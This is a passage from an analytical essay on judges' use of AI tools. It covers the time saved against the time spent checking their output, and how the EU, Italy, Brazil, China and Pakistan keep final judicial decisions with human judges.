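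A court spokesman said ChatGPT was only one of several sources and had not determined the outcome. Critics replied that a chatbot is not a database and that some experts think panels last up to 40 years.

Panels from 2009 had about 12.5 years left in 2024 if they last 27.5 years, and about 25 if they last 40. If compensation covered the electricity lost over the panels' remaining life, using the longer estimate would roughly double the compensation.

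The judge's figure may still have been reasonable, and an expert report in a small dispute could cost more than the loss on the panels. A cheaper safeguard would be for the judge to show both sides the chatbot's answer before ruling and let them respond, for example with the manufacturer's specifications.

People could criticise the figure only because the judge had named ChatGPT in the ruling. A judge who used the same answer without mentioning it would probably have attracted no attention. Reported cases therefore include judges who disclose their use of AI and judges whose staff made obvious mistakes, but not carefully concealed use or unnoticed errors.

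### How much time checking takes back

In the state court survey, judges and law clerks expected AI to save them just over two hours a week in 2026 and about eight within five years. For a judge who works 48 hours a week, saving two hours would allow about 4% more cases, and saving eight would allow 20% more. These are the users' forecasts, not measurements, and people may remember the time a draft saved more easily than the time they spent correcting it.

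In the federal survey, several judges wrote that staff must verify what AI produces. The time that remains is:

*net saving = time to do the task by hand − time to check − error rate × time to redo the task*

Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to research a question by hand and 20 minutes to check a tool's answer, and that the clerk catches every mistake and then starts again. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The companies say their tools have improved significantly since then, so the table also includes a lower rate.

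| Error rate | Minutes spent checking | Average minutes spent redoing work | Net saving per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 17% | 20 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 3 | 37 minutes |

As tools become more accurate, checking accounts for most of the lost time, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. At a 5% error rate, a clerk who stops checking saves another 23 minutes per question, and the answer is correct 19 times out of 20. More accurate tools therefore make skipping the check more tempting, although each skipped check is less likely to do harm.

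Some errors in AI output are much quicker to find than others. One federal judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A clerk could catch that error by searching the transcript for the name, but would have to read the whole transcript to find out whether the summary left out a real witness's most important answer.

A few judges have decided that the saving is not worth the risk. One let law clerks join a pilot of CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, and the chambers then agreed to ban AI for case research and decisions. Another described a clerk who had asked a chatbot to write a memo on a question the clerk had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the memo were fake. The judge did not know which chatbot the clerk had used, so the example does not show how well the tools that courts buy perform.

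Other judges have no clerk who could do the work instead of AI. One state judge who had lost a clerk to budget cuts was using AI to transcribe hearings and compare the material with the law. This may save the judge far more than two hours a week, but there is nobody else in chambers to check the results.

Judges also have to check filings that other people produce with AI. Nearly two-thirds of the state court respondents had seen more AI-written filings from people without lawyers, and 35% blamed AI for longer or inconsistent filings. One federal judge complained that such filings look sophisticated but are often frivolous, which multiplies the work. Some law clerks now use AI tools to identify AI-written briefs. If reading and checking these filings takes a judge two extra hours a week, it cancels the entire time saving that state judges and clerks expected for 2026.

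## Legal rules that reserve decisions to judges

Official rules or guidance in the European Union, Italy, Brazil, China and Pakistan all leave the final decision in a case to a human judge. This is meant to stop AI from formally replacing judges, but AI could still replace them in practice if they sign its output without checking it. Preventing that requires further duties, such as verifying the output, recording when a judge used AI or telling the parties, and the five jurisdictions differ widely on these.

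In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Satterthwaite (2025) argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right to a human judge. As UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Satterthwaite can recommend rules to governments but can't impose them. Satterthwaite also warns that keeping a "human in the loop" often won't ensure that the judge decided independently. The report recommends that judges control which tools their courts adopt, and that courts publish key information about the tools so that people can challenge them.

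### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats court software as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Courts may use high-risk systems, but the systems' makers and users have extra duties. Recital 61 adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include an AI judge. In the EU, the firmest barrier to formally replacing judges is therefore each country's constitution and procedural law.

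The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the categories apply to courts.

| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including in small claims | High-risk |
| Suggests text for a ruling based on the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts to select relevant laws and precedents | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit them |
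| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence, or searches it | Not covered |
| Transcribes hearings, anonymises rulings or assigns cases by workload | Not covered |

The exemptions cover software that performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished. The last exemption gives courts an incentive to have the judge decide first, because a tool that checks a finished draft is exempt from the duties that apply to a tool that writes the draft.

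The rules don't cover timelines or case assignment, but both carry more risk than that suggests. A timeline that omits one event can mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary can. Satterthwaite describes a Polish case-assignment system that gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw and gave others few or none. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice to rule on the system.

The Court of Justice may also draw the distinctions in the table differently, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the Court can interpret the Act with final authority.

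Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act come closest to preventing high-risk systems from replacing judges in practice. Makers must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stay aware of automation bias. A court that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the software's logs for at least six months, and tell people when the software helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone affected by a decision can ask what part the software played. But the Act does not specify how much of a file a judge must read.

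None of these duties applies to courts yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The new date for court software is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Courts that already have a tool by then get longer to comply. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance, unless the design changes significantly. A court could install a drafting tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

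### Italy's 2025 law

Italy already has its own rule, Law 132/2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Italian Law no. 132/2025* (2025). Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) explains that AI may support the administration and logistics of the courts, but only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and adopt measures.

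Italy's rule reserves both the assessment of facts and the final decision to the judge. A judge who lets software settle the facts and then signs the ruling breaks the rule, so on paper Italy forbids software from replacing judges in practice as well as formally. Violations are hard to prove because the rule doesn't define what a judge must do to assess the facts. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* reports that Italy has no mandatory AI training, so judges may also be unprepared to spot the software's mistakes.

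The law also leaves room for argument about drafting. If a judge studies and adopts an interpretation proposed by software, the judge has arguably made the decision, but started from the software's proposal. Palmirani argues that such tools go beyond technical support because they influence the conditions in which judges decide.

### Brazil's duty to verify

Brazil has the most detailed rules of the five. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect in July 2025 and gave courts a year from its publication to adapt existing systems. Judges may use LLMs to support a decision, but they must guide, interpret, verify and review the output, and they remain fully responsible for the ruling. The resolution bans software whose results a person cannot review or change. It also bans basing a judicial decision on predictions of reoffending drawn from personal traits or behaviour,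 so a Brazilian judge probably could not rely on a risk score like the one in Wisconsin.

Whether drafting counts as high-risk depends partly on what the judge does. Software that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts is high-risk and requires audits, continuous monitoring and a published impact assessment. Software that produces supporting text is low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and supervises the final version. The same program could therefore meet the low-risk conditions when one judge uses it but not when another asks it who should win and signs the answer. If the second judge used an outside chatbot this way, that would also break a ban on using such tools for high-risk purposes.

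The court's system must automatically record any use of generative AI to help write a ruling, but the judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling. Auditors can therefore find out about AI use that the losing party is never told about.

The bar association and public prosecutors can see impact assessments and ask a national AI committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights. The committee can refer problems to another authority, but its own monitoring is not disciplinary. Its members from the bar, the prosecution service, public defenders' offices and civil society may speak but not vote, so judges, court staff and members of the CNJ make its decisions.

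### China and Pakistan

In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI from deciding any case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and judges may decline to use it. The document also calls for AI systems to be traceable and open to official examination. These safeguards mostly concern the software and don't require judges to show that they checked a particular draft.

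The same document encourages courts to develop AI that writes legal documents. It also encourages the kind of alerts that can discourage judges from departing from past cases. Satterthwaite notes that Chinese tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which may increase political control over judges. The University of Oxford describes the 2022 document as guidance and reports that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings.

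In April 2025, Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed AI, including JudgeGPT, in its judgment in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*. The court welcomed AI with "careful optimism" as a way to make courts more efficient, according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025). It also held, in a passage Satterthwaite quotes, that people accept justice as legitimate because they believe "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

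That reasoning applies to practical replacement, since a judge who has not read the case has not listened to anyone. But the court stated a principle and left the detailed duties to guidelines. Malik (2025), in *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency*, reported that it recommended other bodies write these guidelines and limit AI to a "facilitative tool". The remarks on AI may also carry less weight as precedent than a ruling on a judge's actual use of it would, because the case was a rent dispute.

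### Sixty drafts a day

Suppose a judge receives 60 AI drafts a day in cases they haven't worked on before, and signs each after two minutes, which takes two hours in total. Reviewers in the Los Angeles audit needed about 14 minutes to check a debt file properly. At that rate, 60 files would take 14 hours, so the judge can't have checked most of them. This volume is plausible, because justices of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice already average more than 60 decisions a day.

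| | What the signing breaks | Who could find out | What a party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nothing in the AI Act yet; later, possibly the court's duty to ensure effective oversight | The court, from its logs | Ask what part the software played; appeal under national law |
| Italy | The rule that only the judge interprets the law and assesses the facts | Colleagues and staff, or inspectors if the court keeps records | Appeal |
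| Brazil | The judge's duty to interpret, verify and review | The court and the national committee, from the automatic records | Appeal; ask the bar association to seek an audit |
| China | The guidance that AI output is for reference only | Court managers | Appeal |
| Pakistan | The principle that AI only assists | Whoever holds the tool's usage records | Appeal, perhaps on fair-trial grounds |

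The judge's conduct clearly violates Brazil's rules. It is hardest to challenge under the EU's rules, which regulate the software and the court more than the individual judge. A court that assigned 60 drafts a day might breach its duty to provide effective oversight, but nobody has tested this. The AI Act also bars supervisory authorities from interfering with courts' judicial work, which limits how closely those authorities could investigate.

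An appeal is a weak remedy in all five systems when a judge leaves the decision to AI. Appeal judges usually examine whether the ruling was right, not how long the first judge spent on it. A party who doesn't know the judge used AI can't complain about it, and the ruling may look normal. Courts commonly have to give reasons, which used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the case, but an LLM writes the reasons along with the result. The party's best evidence would be a visible fault, such as an invented citation or no answer to the main argument. If the AI's draft happened to be correct, the party would probably have no remedy for the judge's failure to decide the case.

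Brazil could narrow this gap by letting the parties see the record of AI use in their own case. A judge who heard the parties in the morning, decided the outcome and told the software what to write may need only two minutes to review the draft. To distinguish this judge from one who signs without checking the draft, a court would have to record not only the signature but also whether the judge gave the software the outcome before it drafted the decision, how long the file was open and what the judge changed.

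### Review that uses up the time saved

Strict review may cancel the benefit of the software. In a passage on "the myth of verification," Satterthwaite argues that judges save no time if they must repeat a tool's work to check it. In some systems, even repeating the work would not be a sufficient check, because a judge can't see whether flawed data influenced the result. VICTOR, which sorts appeals for Brazil's Supreme Court, takes a couple of seconds for a task that takes a person 44 minutes on average, according to figures Satterthwaite cites. An official who redid the task to verify each result would still need the 44 minutes.

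The usual reply is that courts can check more where more is at stake. Brazil's resolution takes this approach by varying human supervision with a tool's risk, degree of automation and impact. If each of the judge's 60 cases would take 20 minutes without AI, and reading a file in full to check a draft takes 15, then checking every draft this way saves at most 5 minutes a case, or 5 hours in total.

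| How the judge handles 60 cases | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 hours |
| Signs each draft after two minutes | 2 hours |
| Checks every draft against the full file | 15 hours |
| Scales the review to the stakes | just under 8 hours |

In the last row, the judge writes the three most serious rulings without AI and checks 12 contested ones in full. The judge spends four minutes on each of the other 45, which are routine, except for five that the court picks at random for a full check. Scaled review saves about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for checking everything. But it would still fill the judge's whole day, leaving no time for hearings, so the court would also have to send this judge fewer drafts.

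The reply depends on identifying routine cases correctly, and the sum in dispute is a poor guide. Satterthwaite points out that people with small claims may depend heavily on the money and should not have to give up a human decision. The AI Act Service Desk likewise does not exempt software that drafts small-claims rulings. An undefended case can also need extra checking, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles showed.

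Brazil's resolution offers better criteria. When the national committee reviews its risk categories, it must consider whether harm would be hard to reverse and whether it would fall on vulnerable people. Courts could apply these criteria to individual cases, so that an eviction would get a full review even if the unpaid rent was small.

The random checks would show whether the short review was safe. Checking five files a day over 220 working days would cover 1,100 files a year, enough to detect serious errors even if they affected well under 1% of routine cases. A second judge should do these checks, because a judge who signs drafts too quickly is unlikely to report it.
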